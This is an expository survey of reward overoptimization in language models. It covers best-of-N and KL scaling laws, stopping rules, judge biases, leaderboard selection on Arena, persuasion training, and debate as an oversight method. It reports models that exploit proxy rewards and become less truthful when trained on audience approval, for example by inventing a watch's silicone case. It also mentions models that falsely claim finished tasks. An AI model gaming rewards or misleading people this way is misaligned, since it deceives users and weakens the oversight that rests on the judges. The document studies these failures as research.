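
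With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed two curves:

- best-of-N: gain = d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · ln d)

The coefficient a sets how quickly the true reward rises at first, and b sets how strongly it bends down. For best-of-N, the true reward peaks at d = a/(2b). If a were 0.6 and b were 0.15, for example, the gain would peak at 0.6 when d = 2, which is 4 nats or about 150 drafts. The gain would fall to zero at d = 4, but reaching that distance, 16 nats, would take over 20 million drafts. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain falls to zero at e times that distance.

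Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, then tested it on up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula still fit, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to data they had already seen.

Larger reward models did better, and the improvement was smooth enough to predict. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a could stay the same for every reward model size, while b shrank as the reward model grew. More data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The study found no clean formula for the effect of data. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so in this setting the larger policy wasn't better at exploiting the proxy.

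Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare optimization pressure across methods, although it works well within a single method. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It didn't raise the gold score reached at a given divergence, though the authors warn that this could depend on their training settings.

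"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the shortfall in a mostly to ordinary noise, as in the example with normal errors, and the downturn to outputs outside the reward model's training range. If that is right, fresh labels should help with the downturn but not with the shortfall from noise. Under simplifying assumptions, dividing the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds b · d · ln k to the final gain, so four rounds would add about 1.4 · b · d.

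The gold model is correct by definition in this design, so the curves leave out any harm from labels that misrepresent what people want.

### How much optimization the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply a formula for the effect of data. In a paper from September, they find that the true gain grows roughly as

√min(K, ln M),

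where K is the KL budget in nats and M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model. Whichever of the two is smaller limits the gain.

Their theoretical model has a large pool of possible responses with independent, normally distributed true rewards. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool relevant. The system sees M comparisons and then picks a relevant response. They prove that its expected gain over the base policy, in standard deviations of the true reward, is at most

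√(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The part with K follows from the normal distribution, since no policy within K nats of the base policy can raise the average by more than √(2K) standard deviations. The part with M follows from the number of responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so the system can at best pick the best of those 2pM, and the best of that many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number.

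They also construct a case that comes close to this ceiling. They take √(2M) responses, compare every pair, and rank them by how many comparisons each response wins. A similar bound holds when the labels are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model.

If p is 1%, the ceiling is about 2.3 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and about 4.2 with 300,000. With 3 million, it would rise only to 4.7.

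Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them into 300,000 comparisons, and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these. They then ran best-of-N for many values of N on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached.

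For the smallest proxy without label noise, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation (R²), compared with 99.0% for a curve in ln M, 80.3% for one in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. Across all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and selection method, the √(ln M) curve explained between 94.7% and 99.2%. The abstract's range of 97% to 99% matches only the runs without label noise. In the noisy runs, about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's preferences.

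The evidence is strong for a logarithm but weaker for its square root. The two curves have nearly the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Statistical tests favor the square root for the two larger proxies without noise, but the plain logarithm fits slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels.

Aouad and colleagues recommend stopping at a KL divergence of about ln(pM), where M is the number of comparisons. Stopping earlier wastes information in the data, and stopping later risks overoptimization. Because the divergence of best-of-N is close to ln N − 1, the recommended number of drafts is proportional to the number of comparisons. With p at 1% and 300,000 comparisons, the limit is 8 nats, or about 8,000 drafts. But p is a stylized quantity that nobody has measured for a real system, so a developer can use the rule to work out how the stopping point should move as data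 accumulate, but not where it is.

The experiments don't test the rule either, because the authors found the best N for each proxy using the gold scores, which a developer wouldn't have. The theory also explains a plateau better than a decline. Its proxy is the best estimate the data allow, so a response that no comparison covers gets an average score, and optimizing harder achieves nothing. A real reward model may give such a response a high score for no good reason. The authors leave human preferences and trained policies to future work.

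### Decline without a reward model

Performance can still peak and then fall under DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained to summarize Reddit posts, with a gold reward model as the judge. With a weak KL penalty, DPO and most of its variants did best after 30–40% of the training data, then got worse as the trained model diverged further from the reference model.

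They attribute the problem to the fixed training data. The labeled pairs come from the starting policy, and DPO's built-in penalty approximates a real KL penalty only while the trained policy stays close to that start. When the policy moves further away, training can lower the probability of both answers in a pair and shift it to unlabeled answers.

The remedy weights each pair by how likely the current policy is to produce its two answers, relative to the starting policy, and caps the weight. As the policy moves away from its starting point, many of the old pairs lose influence and training slows by itself. In the summarization runs, the policy settled at a KL divergence of about 30 nats without a separate test set to decide when to stop. That is three times what best-of-60,000 reaches, another sign that the same KL divergence means different things for different methods. On a public dialogue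 dataset, with GPT-4 as the judge, the remedy's win rate over the dataset's preferred answers was 74.0%, compared with 71.1% for DPO.

### Choosing when to stop

Nearly all of these experiments vary optimization pressure by using more drafts, more training or a weaker penalty. Best-of-10 and best-of-1,000 both send the highest-scoring draft, and none of the curves compares that rule with sending the first draft that scores above an acceptance threshold. A falling curve is therefore a reason to select less hard, which a developer can do by running the same contest with fewer drafts.

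The stopping rules of Kalayci and colleagues end the search when another draft isn't worth its cost. Khalaf and colleagues stop because the next draft may make the result worse. Their method, HedgeTune, needs a sample of outputs with both proxy and true rewards. It converts each proxy reward to its position u in the ranking, from 0 to 1, and estimates the average true reward r(u) at each position. The best N is where one more draft neither helps nor hurts on average:

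∫ r(u) · (1 + N · ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1.

In an invented example, a draft's true reward is u − u¹⁰⁰, where u is its proxy percentile written as a fraction from 0 to 1. True reward rises with the proxy until about the 95th percentile, then falls sharply to zero at the top. If we pick the draft with the highest proxy score out of N, the expected true reward is N/(N + 1) − N/(N + 100). This is 0.49 for one draft, peaks at 0.82 for ten, and falls to 0.49 for a hundred and 0.09 for a thousand.

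Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the expected true reward has at most one turning point as N grows, for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but this is too broad. If the true reward is u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰, its expected value under best-of-N rises to 0.55 at four drafts, falls to 0.45 at about 26, and rises again to 0.58 at 100. The claim holds when the true reward changes direction only once as the proxy rises, which is plausible for many reward models but needs checking. Otherwise, a search for the point where the slope is zero could stop at a local minimum.

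Soft best-of-N draws a fixed number of responses and picks one at random, with the odds tilted toward high scores. A setting controls the tilt. Zero ignores the scores, and a very large value gives ordinary best-of-N. An artificial test reversed the link between proxy and true reward for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. Beyond about 50 responses per draw, tuned soft best-of-N had a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N. A second test used small reward models trained on the labels of a larger one, often with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. Where the proxy was useful at first and then misleading, tuning found the setting with the highest true reward. Where it was misleading from the start, the best setting was zero, which returns the base policy's own answers.

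The tuning needs a sample of true rewards, which can be hard to collect. For sweater advice, someone would have to try the advice on sweaters. A developer can use a stronger, more expensive judge instead, but then the tuning only protects against errors that this judge doesn't share. When errors have heavy tails, a KL limit may not prevent rare disasters. This is one argument for a probability-ratio cap, which limits how many times more likely any output can become.

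### Correcting the score

A developer can also make the reward model's high scores more trustworthy instead of selecting less. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that looks unfamiliar. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal signals on typical answers. The network predicts those signals badly on unusual answers, and the size of its error becomes the penalty. The system still sends the highest-scoring answer, but it ranks the answers after subtracting the penalty.

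The test used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with up to 512 drafts per question. The true reward was whether the final answer was correct. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school math), MATH-500 (harder math) and BigBench-Hard (a mix of difficult reasoning tasks). The small network was trained only on answers to GSM8K problems.

| Selection by | GSM8K, peak → 512 drafts | MATH-500, peak → 512 drafts | BigBench-Hard, peak → 512 drafts |
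|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, but accuracy at 512 drafts was still 1.5 points below its peak. On the two harder tests, sending the most familiar-looking answer (bottom row) was more accurate than using the reward model, with or without the penalty.

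The reward model ranked one wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The answer was long, went through numbered steps and ended without the required format. But the penalty measures how unfamiliar an answer is, not whether it is wrong, so it would also penalize a correct answer that took an original approach. Using a network that reproduced the reward model's signals more accurately made the penalty slightly less effective, because that network also predicted the unusual answers well.

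Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, describe exactly how errors in the score affect training with a KL penalty of weight β. They first show that the best possible policy π raises the average score over the base policy π₀ by

β · (KL(π‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π)).

In the sweater example with β = 1, the two divergences are 1.14 and 1.52 nats. The average proxy reward therefore rises by their sum, 2.66, from 6.17 to 8.83, while the average true reward falls by about half.

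In tests on summarization and safe responses, best-of-N came close to this limit for every number of drafts up to 10,000, while DPO and two common forms of reinforcement learning fell well short. This result favors best-of-N only if the score is accurate, because a method that needs little divergence to raise the score also needs little divergence to reach outputs that the score overrates.

An error in an answer's score multiplies that answer's odds under the trained policy by e^(error/β). If the score is 2 points too high, then at β = 1 the answer's odds relative to a correctly scored answer are 7.4 times what they should be, and at β = 0.5 they are 55 times what they should be. Weakening the penalty can therefore do much more damage even when the errors haven't changed.

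Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces the errors before they enter that exponent. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the models' errors are independent and average zero, the true reward of the resulting policy approaches that of a policy trained on the true reward as more models are added. The bound on the gap shrinks with the square root of the number of models, so halving it takes four times as many models. They didn't test this result experimentally.

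Reward models with independent errors are hard to get, because developers often build all the models in a group from the same base model and train them on similar data. Averaging their scores then doesn't remove the errors they share.

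## What contests reward: evidence from judges, leaderboards and audiences

Errors that judges share do the most damage when a system is trained to win their approval, because the training keeps pushing it in the same wrong direction. In a contest, judges approve an output by preferring it to another. The judge can be an AI model, a visitor to a public website or a customer choosing between two sales pitches.

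### AI judges and irrelevant features

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether the evaluation format affects how easily tone sways an AI judge. In the pairwise format, the judge saw two answers, in both orders, and picked one or called a tie. In the absolute format, it scored one answer from 1 to 7. The judges were two Llama 3 and two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

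The main test used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six older chatbots. The researchers recorded which answer in each pair the judge preferred. They then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing its facts or correcting its mistakes. They counted a flip if the judge then preferred the rewritten answer. Another test used questions with formatting rules that a program could check. Both answers in a pair obeyed every rule, so the right verdict was a tie.

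| Judge | Flips, absolute | Flips, pairwise | Correct ties, absolute | Correct ties, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 9% | 33% | 85% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 9% | 38% | 93% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 10% | 38% | 87% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 9% | 32% | 88% | 7% |

Pairwise verdicts flipped about 35% of the time, and absolute scores about 9%. The pairwise judges rarely called a tie, although the instructions allowed it. When two answers are equally good on the point in question, the judges seem to pick a winner anyway, based on which style is more appealing.

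Absolute scores may be robust partly because they are coarse, since a judge that gave every answer a 5 would never flip. But coarseness isn't the whole explanation. In a further test, one answer obeyed all three formatting rules and the other broke at least one but sounded assertive. The two large judges' pairwise accuracy dropped sharply, especially when the bad answer broke only one or two rules, while their accuracy with absolute scores barely changed.

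The three styles had almost identical effects on pairwise verdicts, with average flip rates of 35.5%, 35.2% and 34.9%. Confidence, wordiness and flattery are unlikely to be equally persuasive, so perhaps the judges favored any text that o3-mini had polished, whatever the instruction. The verdicts would still have depended on an irrelevant feature, but not the one the experiment set out to measure.

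Tripathi and colleagues also made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive and recomputed the rankings. Under pairwise judging, the three climbed sharply. Under absolute scoring, the bottom three moved less, but they included GPT-4, which was the strongest of the six by most other measures. This suggests that the absolute ranking was inaccurate even though it was more stable.

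These judges date from 2024 and gave their verdicts without first writing out reasons, so newer ones may be harder to distract. By contrast, Guan and Du's pairwise tournament picked correct mathematical solutions more often than separate approvals did, possibly because solutions to a math problem often differ in correctness, which gives a pairwise judge a real difference to detect. Comparison seems to do worst when the real difference is small.

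### A tournament with a judge near chance

Judging research proposals is much harder than checking formatting rules. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether a model shown two proposals for AI safety research can predict which one experienced researchers prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts. The other models scored from about 41% upward, and none was clearly better than chance.

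Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, which ten safety researchers scored from 1 to 5. Pairs of researchers then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The pairwise test included two proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart, so its correct answers come from absolute scores. The format mattered little for Fable 5, which was right 60% of the time when it compared two proposals and 58% when it scored one at a time. That difference is within the sampling error, which is about five points for 92 pairs.

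Suppose a developer runs a knockout tournament between eight proposals, and the judge has the same probability of picking the better one in every match. The best proposal must win three matches to win the tournament. If the judge is right 77% of the time, the best proposal wins 46% of tournaments. This falls to 22% if the judge is right 60% of the time, and to 12.5% at 50%, the same as picking a proposal at random.

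A judge that picks at random is harmless, though the tournament's seven matches achieve nothing. But a judge can also be right half the time because it has a consistent taste that is unrelated to quality. A judge that always picks the more confident proposal would score 50% on a test where confidence and quality are unrelated, and its tournament would select the most confident of the eight proposals every time. This best-of-8 selection would apply about 1.2 nats of optimization pressure, all of it toward confidence.

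The judges in TASTE had preferences of this kind. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Averaging over both orders, as Baig and colleagues did, mostly corrects this. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 points, but with only 18 such pairs, that is about three more correct answers.

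The 77% human figure applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected for a clear difference. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with each other on 53% of pairs, so a tournament with a single human judge and ordinary proposals would also pick winners almost at random. On the web forum LessWrong, one reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 wrote little and had no web search. The models may also have scored low because Opus 4.6 had already filtered the proposals in several rounds of best-of-N, which would tend to remove the differences in quality that models can see.

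### What a leaderboard selects

The best-known contest between language models is Arena, a website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. By May 2025, the site had collected over 3 million votes on more than 400 models.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that Arena fits Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes together and converts them to a scale like the one used in chess, on which a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning a vote. Ranking models by plain win rate would favor those that faced weak opponents. The Bradley–Terry method can rank two models that never met, as long as other matchups connect them, but it assumes that the recorded votes are a fair sample of how each model performs.

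Selective submission violates this assumption. Singh and colleagues examined 2 million votes and found that some companies could test several private versions of a model at once and publish only the best score. Between January and March 2025, Google had 10 private versions on the site, Meta had 27 just before it released Llama 4, and academic laboratories had none. Publishing only the best score is best-of-N applied to whole models, with visitors' votes as the proxy reward.

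Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names to see how much luck affects scores. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. The gap is within the margin of error of about 20 points on each score, but a company that can choose would publish 1,069. With this margin, the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Here the higher-scoring version may also be the better model, though its score will still tend to be too high. The paper's simulations are less helpful for estimating how much a company gains by choosing its best score, because the text gives about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

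Training on Arena data had a larger effect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. It had learned what Arena's visitors ask for and like, which is useful to those visitors but isn't the same as general quality. Access to Arena data was also uneven. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with openly available weights shared about 30%. More than half of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they disclose this.

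In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena said it planned to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions before release, and to mark which models it had retired. It also argued that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly." This is right for the part of the bias that comes from luck. If a model enters the leaderboard on 2,000 votes from the testing period and then gets 8,000 new ones, the boost from luck shrinks to about a fifth of its original size. But new votes don't remove the advantage of a version that the company chose because it appeals to Arena's visitors, since the same kind of visitor casts the new votes. Letting every company test several versions makes the contest fairer, but it also increases the total pressure to please those visitors.

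*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026. In October, Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Arena sells the service to AI developers as well as other businesses, so some of the companies it ranks may also be paying customers.

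IT之家 also describes a new Arena ranking for alignment, which covers whether models take actions that nobody asked for, attribute statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task. A visitor choosing the nicer of two answers could easily miss all of these failures. Arena still publishes the result as a ranking, but each item is a fixed standard that a model can meet or fail without being compared with another model.

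### Training on an audience's choices

Companies may care more about sales than about leaderboards. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The title refers to Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*, about competition that leaves all the competitors worse off.

Two models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. For each item, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different personas, who each read both messages, wrote down their thoughts and chose one.

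El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the message that most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning that led to it, and discards the other message. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict the audience's thoughts. The table gives the trained models' win rates against the untrained model, and the share of test messages that GPT-4o flagged for harmful content. For each measure, the first figure after training is for rejection fine-tuning and the second is for text feedback.

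| Task and model | Win rate after training | Type of harm | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1%, 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.4%, 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3%, 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.4%, 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4%, 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.0%, 7.2% |
| | | Populism | 26.7% | 30.0%, 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2%, 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4%, 6.4% |
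| | | Populism | 23.0% | 24.5%, 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 55.4%, 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.0%, 4.8% |
| | | Unsafe encouragement | 1.6% | 1.7%, 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.8%, 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 6.6%, 5.5% |
| | | Unsafe encouragement | 1.0% | 1.2%, 1.4% |

Harm increased in nine of the ten rows, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78, which is a small discrepancy to call "disinformation".

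Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. The abstract reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, but Qwen went from about 17 flagged posts in 1,024 to about 49. Qwen's 57% rise in misrepresentation under rejection fine-tuning is an increase from about 9 pitches to 15. In a rough calculation that treats the test items as a random sample, only the rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is clearly outside chance variation. The consistent direction of the changes is better evidence than most of the individual figures. The abstract also sets a 6.3% sales gain beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different runs. The sales gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, where deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%, and the 14.0% rise comes from Llama with text feedback.

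The word "bargain" implies that the gain depends on the harm, which the table supports only in part. Qwen's sales pitches became somewhat less honest without selling noticeably better, while Llama's social media posts won more often and contained less disinformation. With text feedback, Llama's win rate in sales rose by 5.9 points, but misrepresentation rose by only 0.3 points. Even if every additional false pitch had turned a loss into a win, over nine tenths of the gain would have come from something else. El and Zou also showed this model's pitches to people, who preferred them to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). The improvement therefore carries over to humans, at least in sales, but this doesn't show that people were responding to the false claims.

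The design also doesn't separate the effect of rivalry from the effect of training for persuasion. Both messages came from the same model, and no competitor adapted in response, whereas a race to the bottom would need repeated rounds in which each side reacts to the other's exaggerations. Rejection fine-tuning amounts to imitating the model's own best-of-2, which is only about 0.2 nats from the starting policy if the imitation is perfect. The main experiments also lack a control in which the same simulated people rate each message alone and the model trains on the highly rated ones. A second missing control, training on randomly chosen messages, would show how much of the change comes from fine-tuning itself.

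The results might well have been similar if the simulated customers had rated single pitches instead of comparing two. They saw only the pitches and not the product description, so they couldn't know that the silicone was invented, and raters would have the same problem. But the flip rates reported by Tripathi and colleagues suggest that comparing two pitches would make customers more sensitive to tone. El and Zou do show that a model can become less truthful by training on the approval of people who can't check its claims. Allowing a competitor to point out the invented silicone would change this, which is the idea behind debate.

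### Flaws that nobody listed in advance

Supporters of contests can reply that a fixed standard catches only the flaws its writers thought of. A checklist for sweater advice might cover clarity, length and completeness, and the bleach answer would pass. Someone who reads it next to an answer recommending wool detergent may wonder why only one involves bleach. Tripathi and colleagues, who favor absolute scores, accept that such scores lack the context a comparison provides and can miss subtle differences.

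Singh and colleagues credit Arena with filling a gap, because multiple-choice tests had failed to reflect the open-ended ways people use chatbots, and Arena's visitors can bring new questions every day. According to IT之家, developers found in 2026 that their models could score well by catering to a benchmark's rules, without having the ability it was meant to measure. Arena argues that fixed benchmarks stop working once a model detects that it is being tested. It has a commercial interest in that argument, but the problem is real. Arena's advantage here comes from the new requests, though, not from the voting, because visitors could type the same requests and rate one answer at a time.

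Some evidence also supports comparison itself. The translators studied by Song and colleagues marked a shared error much more consistently when they saw both translations together. In TASTE, discussion combined with a filter for strong confidence raised agreement between the researchers who judged proposals from 53% to 68%. Transcripts showed that 17% of the disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and another 9% because one didn't know about relevant earlier work. But these researchers were comparing their opinions of the same proposal, and each proposal still got its own score.

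Comparing two outputs exposes a flaw only if one of them lacks it. Two sales pitches that both make up what a product is made of will look equally good to a customer, and models trained on the same audience's choices are likely to learn the same tricks. Developers can still compare outputs side by side to look for flaws that nobody has listed, then add what they find to a fixed standard, without having to reward the winner of each comparison.

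## Debate: a contest between arguments about one answer

When a sales pitch invents a feature, a rival seller who has read the product description can point this out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems in a similar way in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two debaters, usually copies of the same model, argue in front of a judge who knows less than they do, and each earns a reward for winning.

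### The rules and a short debate

Both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge, a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. Training favors answers that survive a challenge, so the developer can afterward use the opening answer without running a debate.

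The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues treat this as something to test in each setting. Their example of counting primes shows how it could hold. Suppose Alice, the first debater, claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are actually six. The judge can add and check whether a single number is prime, but has no time to check the whole range. Alice must therefore split her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob, the second debater, picks a half whose count is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left.

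| Alice's claim in dispute | Alice's split | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 primes in 1–16 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 3 primes in 9–16 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 9–12 |
| 2 primes in 9–12 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 9–10 |
| 1 prime in 9–10 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 9 |

The judge finds that 9 is 3 × 3, so Alice loses. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but the two halves have to add up to the disputed total, so a false total always leaves at least one false half. A range of a billion numbers would need only about 30 splits.

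In a win-rate contest, the judge would choose between "seven" and "six", perhaps by which sounded more confident. In the debate, Bob doesn't need to give a count. The purpose of the rivalry is to find the step where Alice's claim fails, and the judge rules on that step.

Even a choice between two options can narrow in this way. In another of the paper's examples, Alice suggests Alaska for a vacation and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the passport needed for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge can now look up how long a passport takes instead of weighing everything about the two destinations.

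### What the complexity result proves

Irving and colleagues support the proposal with a theorem from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. If a single AI system supplies evidence for it to check, it can answer the questions in NP.

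With two debaters, Alice makes a statement x and Bob replies with y. Alice's claim stands if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that some statement x convinces the judge about question q whatever Bob replies. Each further statement adds another "there exists" or "for all". When the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes counting primes and playing any turn-limited board game perfectly.

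The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. Optimal play can require unlimited computation, which no real debater has. The judge also has to be an error-free algorithm chosen to suit the problem, whereas human judges bring their own beliefs and make mistakes. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy for these reasons. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to look at very little of the debate. The number of places to check grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. In theory, the judge's reading time is a smaller obstacle than the debaters' ability to play well.

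The 2018 paper also reports a small experiment with handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier, which acted as the judge. With six random pixels, the classifier identified 59.4% of the digits. When one debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, the true digit won on 88.9% of the images. That share fell to 74.4% when the lying debater didn't have to name a digit in advance. The debaters couldn't fake pixels, so this setting favors honesty much more than an argument in words does.

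### A guarantee in the form of a threshold

In later theory, the debate is only about whether one claim is correct, and there is no second answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines a successful debate using two probabilities, c above one half and s below one half.

- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest defender gets the judge to accept it with probability at least c, whatever the opponent does.
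- Soundness: if the claim is false, an honest critic keeps the probability of acceptance at or below s, whatever the defender does.

Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between c and s. If the honest side wins 70% of the time, the majority of 11 independent debates is right about 92% of the time. However, repetition corrects only random errors, not a mistaken belief that the judge brings to every debate.

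The debaters compete, but the judge decides whether the claim meets a standard. Training still pushes Alice to maximize the chance that the judge accepts it, as when a model is trained to pass a test, and Bob's job is to make the judge accept fewer wrong answers.

The theory also depends on competition. In a well-known theorem, a single untrusted "prover" can convince a polynomial-time checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this result does not hold when the checking relies on a black box, such as human judgment, that returns verdicts without a formula behind them. Efficient checking becomes possible again when two provers compete.

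### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Bob could win the prime-counting debate by finding the false half each time. In 2020, Barnes described a case in which the honest debater can't do this. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, but it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly find out that the claim is false with a standard test. Alice splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. At least one of these claims must be false, but finding it amounts to factoring the number, for which there is no known fast method. Bob has to guess, and Alice can split the chosen range again. Bob will almost certainly end up in a range without a factor and lose, despite being right.

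This is the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that such arguments emerged naturally in earlier experiments, so the problem isn't confined to number theory.

Doubly efficient debate, from the 2023 paper, avoids it by making the defender write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob points to a faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgments stays fixed however long the argument is. An honest debater also needs little more computation than the task takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a long legal contract, a human rater would have to read only a few sentences.

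This method works only if a complete, checkable argument exists and the defender produces it. A coding system would have to document how and why every piece of its program works. Many true claims rest on scattered evidence or on judgment that nobody can spell out so fully, and the method can't help with those.

Prover–estimator debate, introduced in 2025, also lets the debaters skip most of the argument. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim but doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this process on the chosen subclaim, and a human judges the last one. If Alice named the direction of Bob's error correctly, she gains more the larger the error is.

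Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Together, those estimates imply that the main claim fails. Alice can't reliably gain by challenging them, because any subclaim she picks is probably true and Bob's estimate for it is off by only 0.1. If Alice hides the flaw again one level down, the error shrinks to at most 0.01. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates that Alice can't exploit on average, using computation comparable to Alice's.

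The guarantee that honest provers win requires two further assumptions. The first is that the honest prover can answer every subclaim in its own argument. The second is stability, which means that small errors in the subclaims can't easily overturn the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability e of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρ · e, for some modest ρ. When two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4. An argument that depends on all ten of its subclaims being true has ρ = 10, because ten separate risks of 1% can add up to 10%. If Alice can only support a true claim with unstable arguments, the protocol rejects it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer error, and their protection against false claims doesn't depend on stability.

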